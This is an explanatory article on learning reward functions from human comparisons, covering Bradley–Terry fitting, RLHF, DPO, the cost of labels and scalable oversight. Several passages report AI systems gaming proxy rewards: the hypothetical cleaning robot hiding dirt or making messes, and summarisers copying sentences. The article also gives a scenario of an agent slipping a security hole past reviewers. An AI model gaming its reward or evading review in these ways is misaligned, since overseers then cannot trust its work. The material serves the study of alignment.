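# Learning reward functions from costly human judgement, and using AI to improve that judgement

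## Why do some tasks need a reward learned from human judgement?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called the agent, by trial and error, using a numerical score instead of instructions. At each step, the agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a score, called the reward, that measures how good the result was. One complete attempt at the task, such as a single game, is called an episode. The agent chooses its actions by a rule called the policy, which today is usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to make actions followed by high reward more likely.

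For many tasks, nobody can write the reward as a formula. In reward learning, people instead judge samples of the agent's behaviour, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their judgements, and the agent trains on the predictions. Chatbot developers use a version of this method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the agent chooses words instead of movements.

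In the textbook formulation the agent's aim is to make the expected sum of its rewards as large as possible, usually with later rewards counting for less:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here π is the policy, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight, and E is the average over all random outcomes. The formula assumes that a reward follows every action and that the agent sees it.

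Reinforcement learning needs a reward that can be computed many times during training. Video games can easily supply one, even ten million times, because the program already keeps score. It is harder to write a reward for household tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how to write a function that judges from camera pixels whether the table is clean. A short story is even harder to score, because there is nothing to measure except what readers think of it. With a research plan, even the readers may have to wait years to find out whether it was any good.

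Rewarding something that is easy to measure and normally goes along with success can fail, because a system may find ways to raise the measure without doing the task. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with an imaginary robot that cleans offices. If the robot earns reward for seeing no mess, it can get a perfect score by closing its eyes. If it earns reward for each mess it cleans up, it can make more messes. If the designer notices that a robot uses more bleach when it cleans more, and therefore rewards bleach use, the robot can earn reward by pouring bleach down the drain. Economists know this pattern as Goodhart's law: a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target.

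The robot is fictional, but the paper also cites a real case. An evolutionary search for a circuit that could keep time instead produced a radio that picked up the regular emissions of a nearby computer. The search had not malfunctioned; it had found a circuit that scored highly under the rule as written. A designer can patch each loophole after it turns up, but Amodei and colleagues doubt that carelessness alone explains the loopholes. They attribute them to general causes, such as a robot's partial view of the room, that make the right objective hard for anyone to write.

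The opinion the office's occupants would hold after inspecting the result for a few hours is closer to what they want. This opinion is the ground-truth evaluation, the judgement used as the real standard. A proxy reward is anything easier to obtain that stands in for it during training, such as the amount of visible dirt or a smile from the user.

An agent can sometimes learn a task from human demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from them, and imitation learning copies the demonstrated behaviour directly. Both need someone who can perform the task, which rules out, for instance, controlling a robot with many joints and a body quite unlike a human one. Copying also has a drawback when people can perform the task. In *Efficient feedback*, an essay on the reference site Arbital, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considers a question-answering system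 trained on model answers written by people. Any answer unlike the human one scores zero, however good it is, and the system learns to guess at common-sense facts when it should admit it doesn't know them. Judging requires less of people than demonstrating, because they only have to recognise a good result.

A person could watch the agent and give the reward by hand, but Christiano and colleagues call this "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They say the amount of human feedback has to fall by several orders of magnitude. Raters, the people who judge behaviour for training, also have to keep working for as long as the training lasts. A collection of labelled photographs can train any number of image classifiers, but a rating of an answer applies to the system that gave it, and *Efficient feedback* points out that a system's answers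 keep changing as it learns.

Several research groups had built small systems of this kind before 2016. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, in which a trainer presses one key for approval and another for disapproval while the agent learns to predict the key presses and picks the action with the highest prediction. Nine people trained it to play Tetris. By the third game it cleared about 66 lines on average, while the other methods in the paper's comparison table cleared five or fewer. Some of those methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games, so TAMER learned faster but did not reach the highest skill. In *APRIL*, by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), an expert only had to say whether each new attempt beat the best one so far. On two simulated problems, driving an underpowered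 car up a hill and choosing doses of a cancer drug, about 15 attempts were enough to match a method that had started from an expert demonstration. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, had the expert compare pairs of brief excerpts with a common starting point instead of whole attempts. In both 2012 papers the "expert" was a computer program, so only TAMER shows what real people can teach. All three systems worked on problems far smaller than the ones that came later.

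### Seeing the reward only sometimes

Christiano, by then at UC Berkeley, described a general form of the problem in an informal 2016 essay and called it semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent goes through many episodes and sees its reward on only a few, but its performance counts on all of them. A reliable evaluation therefore exists, but it takes too many resources to carry out often. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Christiano co-wrote, draws heavily on the essay.

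An agent could learn in the ordinary way from only the episodes that have a label, meaning one recorded judgement. Amodei and colleagues treat this as the baseline to beat and expect it to be very slow. The hope is to use the unlabelled episodes as well, and so learn almost as fast as if every episode had a label. One way to do this is to predict the missing rewards, but other methods also learn from unlabelled episodes.

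In this formulation, easy-to-collect signals serve only as evidence about the true reward. Suppose the cleaning robot's true reward is the result of a detailed human inspection. From a few inspections, the robot could learn that the answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the result quite well, and later that a check for visible dirt predicts it nearly as well and takes even less effort. It could then practise for a long time using only the dirt check. If it sweeps a mess under the rug, the floor looks clean but the inspection score is still low, so the robot gains nothing and makes the dirt check a less useful predictor. Under a hand-written reward for a clean-looking floor, the same trick would have earned full reward.

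In the random version of this problem, labels fall on a random subset of episodes, while in the active version the agent can request labels where they would teach it most. Amodei and colleagues find the active version more interesting and illustrate it with an Atari game whose score is hidden. An agent might work out most of the scoring from a few well-chosen requests, such as asking how many points it received when an enemy ship blew up.

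A method can use more practice to reduce the number of labels it needs, or the reverse, so comparing methods requires an exchange rate. Christiano suggested N + 1000F, where N is the number of episodes and F is the number of those that are labelled. One label then counts as much as a thousand episodes, and a lower total is better. Suppose one method reaches the desired standard after 100,000 episodes with 500 labels. Its total is 100,000 + 500,000, or 600,000. A second method that needs 300,000 episodes but only 100 labels has a total of 300,000 + 100,000, or 400,000, so it is better despite needing three times the practice. If all of the first method's episodes had been labelled, its total would have been 100.1 million. The weight of 1000 is a convention. The two methods tie at a weight of 500, and the first is better at any lower weight. A lower weight might suit a physical robot, because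 each episode takes minutes and wears out the motors.

The comparison assumes that both methods reach the standard, which is harder to check with few labels. Suppose episodes are chosen for labelling at random, and the robot hides dirt under the rug in 1,000 of them. The chance that none of those 1,000 is labelled is under 1 per cent with 500 labels over 100,000 episodes, but about 72 per cent with 100 labels over 300,000 episodes. An agent can therefore collect a lot of predicted reward before anyone judges an episode in which it hides dirt. This can lead to over-optimisation, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the ground-truth evaluation falls.

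Other work has the agent itself decide whether a label is worth its cost. In *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020; first presented at a workshop in 2016), the agent chooses at every step whether to see its reward, and each look subtracts a fixed penalty from its score. Its goal is to maximise total reward, including rewards it did not see, minus total penalties. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018) describes how the problem changes with the size of the penalty. When the penalty is tiny, the agent can look every time and use an ordinary algorithm. When it is large compared with anything the agent could earn, the agent should never look and should act on what it already believes. The agent has to choose when to look only if the penalty falls between these extremes.

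Learning is harder when the learner must pay to see each reward. Krueger and colleagues quantify this for the simplest case, a row of slot machines with unknown average payouts. The worst-case loss, compared with always playing the best machine, grows like the square root of the number of rounds, n, when payouts are visible, and like n to the power 2/3 when each look has a fee. Over a million rounds, that is roughly 1,000 against 10,000, ignoring constants. The loss grows faster with a fee because the player owes the full fee every time they test two nearly equal machines, whereas the same test loses very little when payouts are free to see.

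A reward that the agent does not see differs from a reward of zero, though the two are easy to confuse. In chess, a program that scores only wins and losses gives a reward of zero on almost every move, and the agent sees each zero. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) illustrates the difference with a small example. An agent earns a reward for reaching the last cell of a grid, and a button switches on a monitor that shows the reward but penalizes the agent for using it. The best policy is to walk to the last cell and leave the monitor off. The agent then collects a reward that it never observes, as a well-trained cleaning robot would on nearly every working day.

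### Too expensive to judge, or too hard

In all of these settings, the right answer is available to anyone who spends the resources to get it. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) also allows for rewards that stay hidden whatever the agent does, in which case the best policy is the one with the best worst-case outcome. Human raters add another difficulty, because they can look at what the agent did and still give the wrong answer.

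Researchers have used "scalable oversight" for the problems of both costly judgements, which people could make well with enough time, and infeasible ones, which people could not make reliably even then. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues used it to mean getting a system to respect an objective that is too expensive to evaluate often. In 2022, Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* defined it as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires.

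In *Scalable Oversight as a Quantitative Rather Than Qualitative Problem*, Buck Shlegeris (2024) argues that people who think about oversight focus too much on infeasible judgements, and that the more central case is an AI system that takes a great many actions, each of which a person could understand after a long investigation. In an example from the discussion under the post, an AI agent fixes a bug in a large program and submits the change. A reviewer can study the code, the tests and the full record of the agent's work, and judge both how good the change is and whether the agent has slipped in a security hole. That may take a day, which is too long to spend on each of ten thousand changes. Whoever oversees the system therefore has to decide how much effort to spend reviewing each action, and the less they spend, the more likely they are to miss subtle problems.

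Shlegeris grants that if checking an action would take more than the project's whole budget, it makes no difference whether the check is unaffordable or impossible. He claims that such cases are rare for the systems that matter first, which will not be that much smarter than people, and whose dangerous actions would probably be discovered if the whole budget went into examining them. This is a judgement of plausibility, not a measurement, and it applies to fewer cases as systems improve.

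Raters can also find the boundary hard to see. Suppose an agent has to draw an original picture and instead copies an obscure one with small changes. The agent needs only one source to make the copy, but the rater would have to check every existing picture to rule out copying. That is possible in principle, though it would take a huge amount of work. In practice, the rater doesn't recognise the picture and marks it as original, and the wrong label looks the same as a correct one.

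If judgement is costly but sound, more money buys more correct labels, and a method that needs fewer labels is a clear improvement. Shlegeris suggests that if large models learn more from each example, the best plan could be to buy a small number of labels, each far more expensive than those in use at the time. Speed matters as well as price, because an agent may have to wait for a review, and training that continues as the agent acts works worse when labels arrive late. But if raters make the same mistake every time, extra labels teach the reward model to predict the mistake more accurately. The judgement itself has to improve, which is the purpose of amplification, where a person works with AI assistants to judge better than the person could alone. The same assistance could also make ordinary judgements cheaper, which Shlegeris considers its more central use.

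## How is a reward function fitted to human comparisons?

A person who watches two short clips of a robot can usually say which shows the better behaviour. Reinforcement learning needs a number at every step, but the person gives only one choice for each pair of clips. Researchers infer the numbers from these choices with a statistical model, in which a hidden reward makes some choices more likely than others. They then search for the rewards that best explain the choices people made.

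### From choices to rewards

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the usual model in 1952. Each item has a positive strength, and its chance of beating another item is its share of their combined strength. An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times out of four. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

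*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* applies the idea to clips. The reward model gives each step a number, based on what the agent observed and did, and R is the sum of those numbers over the clip. Rewards can be negative and strengths cannot, so the strength of a clip is exp(R), which is always positive. The probability that a person prefers clip 1 is then

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))

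Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(R₁) gives the right-hand form. This is σ(R₁ − R₂), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

To fit the reward model, training minimises the cross-entropy loss, a standard measure of how badly predicted probabilities match what happened. For one comparison it is

loss = −[μ₁ log P + μ₂ log(1 − P)]

If the rater chose clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If the rater chose clip 2, the values swap, and for a tie both are ½. Raters could also answer "can't tell", and the method discarded those answers.

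Suppose the reward model gives R₁ = 2 and R₂ = 1. The predicted probability that the rater prefers clip 1 is 0.731. The loss is −log 0.731, or 0.313, if the rater picks clip 1, and −log 0.269, or 1.313, if the rater picks clip 2.

The gradient, which tells training how to change the rewards, is simple:

∂loss/∂R₁ = P − μ₁ and ∂loss/∂R₂ = μ₁ − P

Training moves each reward against its gradient. If the rater in the example picks clip 1, as the model predicts, R₁ goes up and R₂ goes down, each with a gradient of size 0.269. If the rater picks clip 2, R₁ goes down and R₂ goes up, each with a gradient of size 0.731, so a surprising choice moves the rewards nearly three times as much. Over many raters, these changes cancel if 73.1 per cent pick clip 1, so the size of the reward gap reflects how often people disagree. If everybody picks clip 1, the gap keeps growing until something else limits it.

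A single choice between two clips does not show which moment decided it. The update adjusts the predicted reward at every step of both clips, and the network needs many comparisons to learn which observations and actions tend to occur in the preferred clips.

Raters also make mistakes, and the basic formula barely allows for them. With a gap of 10 between two clips, it gives the worse one a chance of about 1 in 22,000. A rater who presses the wrong key therefore produces a loss of 10 and a large gradient, meaning that training strongly shrinks a gap that was right. Christiano and colleagues reasoned that raters err at a constant rate, however obvious the better clip is, so they assumed that raters answer at random 10 per cent of the time. Half of those random answers favour clip 1, so the probability in the example becomes 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.05, or 0.708. The predicted chance of choosing the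 worse clip now never falls below 5 per cent, and no single label can produce a loss above about 3. At a gap of 10, the gradient from one mistake drops from almost 1 to less than 0.001. It drops just as much when the rater is right and the reward model is confidently wrong, so some real errors take longer to correct.

### What comparisons leave open

The formula depends only on the difference R₁ − R₂. Changing the rewards from 2 and 1 to 7 and 6 leaves every probability unchanged, so no number of comparisons can determine the overall level of reward. Both clips have the same number of steps, so a constant added to every step's reward cancels too. That constant makes no difference to an agent whose episodes all last equally long. It matters a lot if the agent can end an episode early, because adding 1 per step encourages it to continue and subtracting 1 encourages it to stop. The researchers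 removed early endings from the 2017 experiments because ending an episode when the robot falls over gives the agent information about the task that didn't come from the raters.

Comparisons must also connect the items they rank. *ResponseRank* (2025) summarises the classical result that, for a fixed set of items, the data determine the rewards up to a constant shift if a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. An item that never loses has no finite best estimate. If raters compare poems only with poems and computer programs only with programs, the labels don't determine whether a good poem should outscore a bad program. A neural network will still score both, because it carries patterns over from one item to another. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the classical guarantees don't cover this case, because the older theory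 concerns players who meet repeatedly in an arena, whereas a reward model is one network that has to score every prompt and answer.

The model also makes assumptions about people. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four that are often violated in practice: preferences are transitive, they depend on a single score for each answer, only the difference between two scores matters, and who the rater is doesn't matter. These assumptions are strong. For example, if people prefer A to B by three to one, and B to C by three to one, the model implies that they prefer A to C by nine to one. And if half the raters want short answers and half want long ones, the best-fitting reward scores both lengths equally, so a policy trained on it gets no guidance about length.

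### The training loop

The 2017 method keeps two kinds of network, the policy and the reward model, and updates them through three processes.

In one process, the policy acts, the reward model predicts a reward for each step, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total predicted reward. Because the reward model keeps changing, the researchers chose policy-gradient algorithms, which directly adjust the probabilities of actions and had worked well with changing rewards before.

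Another process cuts pairs of one- to two-second clips from the policy's attempts and sends them to a rater. It favours pairs on which several reward models disagree. Unlike the clips of Wilson and colleagues, the two clips usually start from different situations, so one may show an agent that was already in trouble. Raters therefore had instructions to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and to ignore how the agent got into its starting situation. For the Atari games, raters first had to play the game for five minutes.

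The remaining process refits the reward model to the collected comparisons and passes the new version back to the policy. All three processes run at once, without waiting for one another. On Atari, the reward model typically processed one label for every ten steps of play. It cycled through only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new ones carried enough weight.

A policy that starts learning from an untrained reward model could learn bad behavior and never recover. For Atari, the researchers therefore collected 500 comparisons of random play and trained the reward model on them before the policy began to learn. After that, they collected labels at a decreasing rate. In the robot tasks, the rate had halved by the time the agent had acted for two million frames.

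Raters have to keep providing labels during training because the policy keeps reaching situations that no rater has judged. When the researchers collected all the labels at the beginning, the reward model sometimes captured only part of the task. In Pong, a table-tennis game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the rallies went on indefinitely.

Comparisons don't determine the learned reward's average level, so the researchers set it to zero. They also fixed the reward's standard deviation at 1 in the robot tasks and 0.05 on Atari, where the smaller value let them reuse the algorithm settings that suited the real game score.

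The reward is the average output of an ensemble of three reward models. Each model trains on its own sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement, so some comparisons appear more than once and others not at all. The models' outputs differ arbitrarily in level and spread, so the method normalises them before averaging to keep the model with the largest outputs from dominating.

Finally, a fraction 1/e (about 37 per cent) of the data is held out from each reward model's training. A model that memorises its training labels will do much worse on the held-out data. The method adjusts a penalty on large network weights to keep the held-out loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. The penalty also limits how far apart the model pushes the rewards of two options when every comparison favours the same one.

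### Comparisons and other kinds of feedback

A rater could score each clip instead of comparing two. Christiano and colleagues tested this by fitting the reward model to each clip's true total reward. In the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because reward sizes varied so widely that the exact numbers were hard to predict. On Atari, where the researchers kept little more than the sign of each reward, neither method was consistently better. Because a program supplied the scores, the test shows which signal a network learns from more easily, but not which one people give more reliably. The researchers did report that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, but they gave no measurement of this.

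They also compared clips with single frames, but only in the robot tasks. Single frames would have needed significantly more comparisons to reach the same result. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per clip but less per frame. Raters needed some time just to understand a very short clip, and beyond a certain length, rating time grew in proportion to clip length. The researchers aimed for the shortest clips in that proportional range, so that raters spent little of their time working out the scene.

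When raters judge written answers, ranking several at once produces more comparisons for each answer they read. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how OpenAI had raters rank four to nine answers to each prompt for InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Those pairs overlap heavily, and shuffling them into the data as separate judgements made the reward model overfit. OpenAI instead kept all the pairs from one prompt together and averaged their losses.

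The Plackett–Luce model gives the probability of a whole ranking. It treats the ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all the answers, then the best of those that remain, and so on. If three answers have rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and are ranked in that order, the first choice has probability 0.665 and the second 0.731, so the full ranking has probability 0.486. With only two answers, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

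Raters can also say how much better one answer is, but developers mostly discard this and keep only which answer was preferred. Meta tried to use it in Llama 2 by requiring the preferred answer's reward to exceed the other's by a margin that depended on the two ratings. For example, ratings of 5 and 2 would give a margin of 3. Rewards of 2 and 1 would then produce a loss of 2.127 instead of 0.313, even though they rank the answers correctly. Meta dropped the margin in Llama 3 after its benefit shrank with scale.

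A thumbs-up or thumbs-down from an ordinary user takes almost no effort, but it applies to only one answer, so the Bradley–Terry loss cannot use it directly. A correction, in which the rater edits the answer, yields a comparison (the edited version beats the original) and shows where the fault was. Corrections take longer, however, and like demonstrations, they require a rater who can do the task. Written comments can explain why an answer is bad, but need an extra step to become a training signal. Comparisons require the least skill from the rater while still ordering the alternatives. But as Lambert points out, both answers in a pair can be wrong, and the label records only that one is better.

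### From clips to written answers

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The standard reward model gives one score to the whole answer, although developers could reward each token, as the 2017 method rewards each step. Developers usually build the reward model by adding a small output layer to a trained language model. This layer turns the model's internal state at the last token into a single number, r(x, y), for prompt x and answer y. The loss is unchanged, with the two answers' scores in place of R₁ and R₂. According to Lambert, developers most often train on each comparison only once, to avoid overfitting.

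The policy needs a new restraint. In the 2017 experiments it began with random behaviour, so there was nothing worth preserving. A language model begins with fluent writing and broad knowledge, and the reward model has mostly seen answers much like the ones it already gives. Far from those answers, the predicted reward is a guess. Training therefore maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the policy, π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has drifted. It is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the answers that the policy writes. An answer that has become ten times as likely as it was contributes log 10, or 2.3. With β = 0.1 that takes 0.23 off its reward, so making the answer so common pays only if its reward is high enough.

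Lambert reports that most RLHF systems in 2026 still use this penalty. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, uses a moving reference point instead, an average of recent versions of the policy. The system also updates the reward model and the policy after every batch of 64 prompts, which is much closer to the continuous loop of 2017 than to the common practice of collecting all the comparisons first.

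With the penalty in place, the best policy has an exact formula:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. The best policy reweights the starting model's probabilities towards answers with high reward. If two answers are equally likely at the start and have rewards of 2 and 1, the best policy writes the one with the higher reward 73.1 per cent of the time at β = 1, 88.1 per cent at β = 0.5, and more than 99.99 per cent at β = 0.1.

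### Training without a separate reward model

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues turned this formula round and arrived at direct preference optimisation (DPO). Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, far too many to compute. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that depends on the policy alone:

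loss = −log σ(β log(π(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)))

Here y₁ is the answer the rater chose and y₂ is the one they rejected. The policy also serves as a reward model. An answer's implicit reward is β times the log of the ratio of its current probability to its probability before training. Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with the largest updates on pairs where the rejected answer has the higher implicit reward.

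PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that made RLHF popular, needs four networks: the policy, the frozen reference, the reward model, and another that estimates future reward. DPO needs only the first two, and it can compute the reference probabilities once and store them. It trains on a fixed set of comparisons, without generating new answers. Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 among the models trained with DPO, and thinks most practitioners should start with it. Lambert also reports that in controlled comparisons DPO and its variants perform "a hair behind" reinforcement learning, and that the choice of algorithm matters far less than the data and the starting model.

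One problem is that the loss depends only on how much the chosen answer's probability changes relative to the rejected answer's. Suppose β is 0.1. If the chosen answer becomes twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.626. It falls by the same amount if the chosen answer becomes half as likely and the rejected one an eighth as likely. In practice, both probabilities often fall, and the lost probability goes to other answers, which may not appear in the data.

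In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) identify a related problem with poor starting models. Suppose the starting model writes the rejected answer 100 times as often as the chosen one, the reward gap is 1, and β is 0.5. The best policy under the penalty multiplies the odds of the chosen answer by exp(2), or 7.4, so it still writes the rejected one 13.5 times as often. The DPO loss for this policy has fallen to 0.313. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF then have different objectives. That seems too strong, because the substitution behind DPO holds whichever answer the policy makes more likely, and because, as they acknowledge, the RLHF optimum also makes the rejected answer more likely. Their result does show that a falling loss is no evidence that the policy now makes the chosen answer more likely than the rejected one. They also find that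 DPO's updates weaken as training proceeds, which can leave the policy stuck.

Whether the two methods produce equally good policies depends on what each network can represent. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) proved that the policies are equally good given unlimited data and sufficiently expressive networks. If only the policy network is too limited, a separate reward model is at least as good and sometimes strictly better. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO has the advantage because it trains the policy directly on the preferences. This can easily happen. InstructGPT, for example, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters for a policy with 175 billion.

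With limited data, fitting a separate reward model can require far fewer comparisons than DPO. Shi and colleagues constructed a task in which only k of d features affect the true reward. After n comparisons, a reward model that uses this sparsity has an error of roughly k log d / n, while DPO's error is at least of order d / n. If 10 of 1,000 features are relevant, these rates are about 69/n and 1,000/n, ignoring constants. The task is artificial, but it shows how a simple reward can correspond to a policy that is much harder to learn directly.

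Experiments on real preference data give a more mixed result. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests explicit reward models (with the added output layer) against implicit ones, both trained on the same comparisons from the same six language models of up to 8 billion parameters. The explicit models were usually better at picking the preferred answer, especially after the researchers paraphrased or translated the answers. On mathematics and code, which were new to both, the implicit models did as well or better. The researchers attribute the implicit models' weakness to their dependence on exact wording. Raising the implicit reward of one answer can leave the reward of a differently worded answer with the same meaning unchanged, or even lower it.

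They also showed that an implicit reward model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to produce them, which rules out the need to learn both as the reason it does worse. In a test with routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start, the implicit model recognised valid routes with 99.3 per cent accuracy, against 98.0 per cent for the explicit one, but did not produce a single valid route.

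Some criticisms of DPO also apply to separate reward models. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes DPO as prone to favouring long answers and overfitting noisy labels, partly because its implicit reward has no upper limit. A standard reward model's output has no upper limit either, and when raters are unanimous, the Bradley–Terry loss pushes both methods to keep widening the gap between the rewards of the preferred and rejected answers. Variants of DPO address this by assuming that some share of the labels is wrong, much as the 2017 method assumed that some answers were random.

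The age of the data may matter more. Ordinary DPO trains on answers that earlier or different models wrote, and the policy moves away from them as it learns. Iterative versions are meant to fix this, but they often begin by fitting an explicit preference model, which ordinary DPO does not use. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) compares the two kinds of model on newly generated answers and reports that the explicit one classified them more accurately and gave probabilities closer to the true ones.

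Asghari and colleagues found that updating the policy on fresh comparisons, without a separate reward model, gave somewhat better results than conventional RLHF on a fixed set. Adding a reward model to the fresh comparisons gave clearly better results still. However, their raters were simulated by a program that chose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, so the reward model was guaranteed to have the right form for them and would fit real raters less well.

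In its basic form, DPO learns only from pairs that people have judged, whereas a separate reward model can also score unlabelled answers for the language model to train on. This is DPO's main disadvantage when judgements are costly. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues hoped to beat the baseline of learning only from labelled examples.

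## How much human judgement does training take?

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) gives a baseline for how many comparisons a person must make to train an agent. Its experiments cover eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Each task has a programmed "true" reward, which the researchers used to measure results and hid from the agents that learned from comparisons. They trained some agents on people's choices between clips, some on synthetic labels from a program that always picks the clip with the higher true reward, and some on the true reward itself.

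### Robots and Atari games

On the robot tasks, training on 700 human comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. Raters took three to five seconds over each pair, so 700 comparisons took between 35 minutes and an hour. With 1,400 synthetic labels, the agents did slightly better than with the true reward. The researchers guess that the learned reward also credits behaviour that usually comes just before success, so the agent is rewarded earlier. Small differences involving the human results mean little, because each human result comes from a single run and the others are averages of five. On two of the eight tasks, the rater was one of the researchers.

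Atari games were harder. Raters gave 5,500 comparisons per game, and results varied a lot between games. On BeamRider and Pong, agents trained on just 3,300 synthetic labels matched or came close to agents trained on the true reward. On Seaquest and Qbert, agents trained on synthetic labels eventually came close too, but learned more slowly. On Space Invaders and Breakout, they improved substantially but never reached the same level as agents trained on the true reward.

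On most games, agents trained on human labels did about as well as agents trained on the same number of synthetic labels, or slightly worse. They often did about as well as agents trained on 40 per cent fewer synthetic labels, which would make 5,500 human comparisons equivalent to about 3,300 synthetic ones. The researchers suggest this was because raters made mistakes, contractors working on the same run judged differently, and uneven working hours concentrated the labels on a few stretches of play. Human labels clearly failed on Qbert, in which the player hops around a pyramid changing the colour of its blocks, and the agent never beat the first level. Synthetic labels did eventually work there, so the problem was probably the human judgements. The researchers note that short clips of Qbert can be confusing.

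On two tasks, human feedback worked better than the programmed reward. In Ant, a four-legged robot has to run to the right, and the instructions told raters to care first about whether it was standing upright. The programmed reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. In Enduro, a racing game, the agent has to pass other cars, which almost never happens when it drives at random. Raters tended to favour any progress towards passing a car, and the agent ended up ahead of one trained by the same kind of algorithm on the real score. Raters who recognise a good start can reward it even when the programmed reward doesn't, which synthetic labels can't do because they are computed from that reward.

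These results took feedback on a tiny part of the agent's experience. Each Atari comparison shows two 25-step clips, so 5,500 comparisons cover at most 275,000 of the 50 million steps in a run, or 0.55 per cent.

The researchers also taught behaviours that had no programmed reward. A one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons in less than an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an Enduro agent learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300. The researchers made these comparisons themselves and judged the results from video, so the examples show that the method can work, but not how well it would work for someone unfamiliar with it.

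### Why labels looked cheap in 2017

The paper gives rough costs for one Atari run. Renting a machine for a day cost about $25. Five thousand labels took roughly five hours, or about $36 at the US minimum wage, which is 0.7 cents a label. The researchers concluded that they were "already hitting diminishing returns" from reducing the number of labels further, because computing cost about as much as the labour.

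The arithmetic supports them. A perfect method that needed no labels would have cut the bill from $61 to $25, and one that halved the number of labels would have saved $18. But the result depends on a judgement that anyone can make in a few seconds. If each label takes minutes of reading or requires a rater with a medical degree, labour becomes a larger part of the bill and reducing the number of labels becomes worthwhile again. Reading time was the first of these to increase.

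### The first language models

Two years later, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), from OpenAI, applied the method to text. Raters picked the best of four continuations, so that they could judge several after reading the opening once. Few labels were enough for simple matters of style. After 5,000 comparisons, raters preferred the fine-tuned model to the original 88 per cent of the time when the aim was cheerful text, and 86 per cent when it was vivid description. Increasing the number of comparisons to 20,000 made no clear difference.

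For summarisation, the researchers collected 60,000 labels for each of two sources, Reddit posts and news articles, and the models learned to copy whole sentences. Raters preferred the models' summaries to ones written by people 96 per cent of the time on Reddit and 84 per cent on news, but they liked the output of a program that simply copied the first three sentences even more. The instructions penalised inaccuracy but not copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. Some raters also seem to have looked for copying as a quick way to check that a summary was accurate.

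The researchers agreed with the raters they hired less often than with one another. On these four-way choices, where guessing gives 25 per cent agreement, the researchers agreed with one another about 60 per cent of the time. They agreed with the raters 46 per cent of the time on Reddit summaries and 38 per cent on cheerful text. It is hard to tell from this experiment how much the models would have improved with more labels, because the researchers had only one training run for each number of labels, and runs vary considerably. On Reddit, the model with 60,000 labels easily beat the one with 15,000 but lost to the one with 30,000.

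The follow-up put much more effort into the quality of each label. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, paid raters by the hour, trained them on shared examples, answered their questions in a chat room and dismissed those who did worst. Before comparing two summaries, raters wrote down what they took each one to mean without seeing the original post, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. On one set of pairs, they agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time. Guessing between two summaries would give 50 per cent agreement, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2019.

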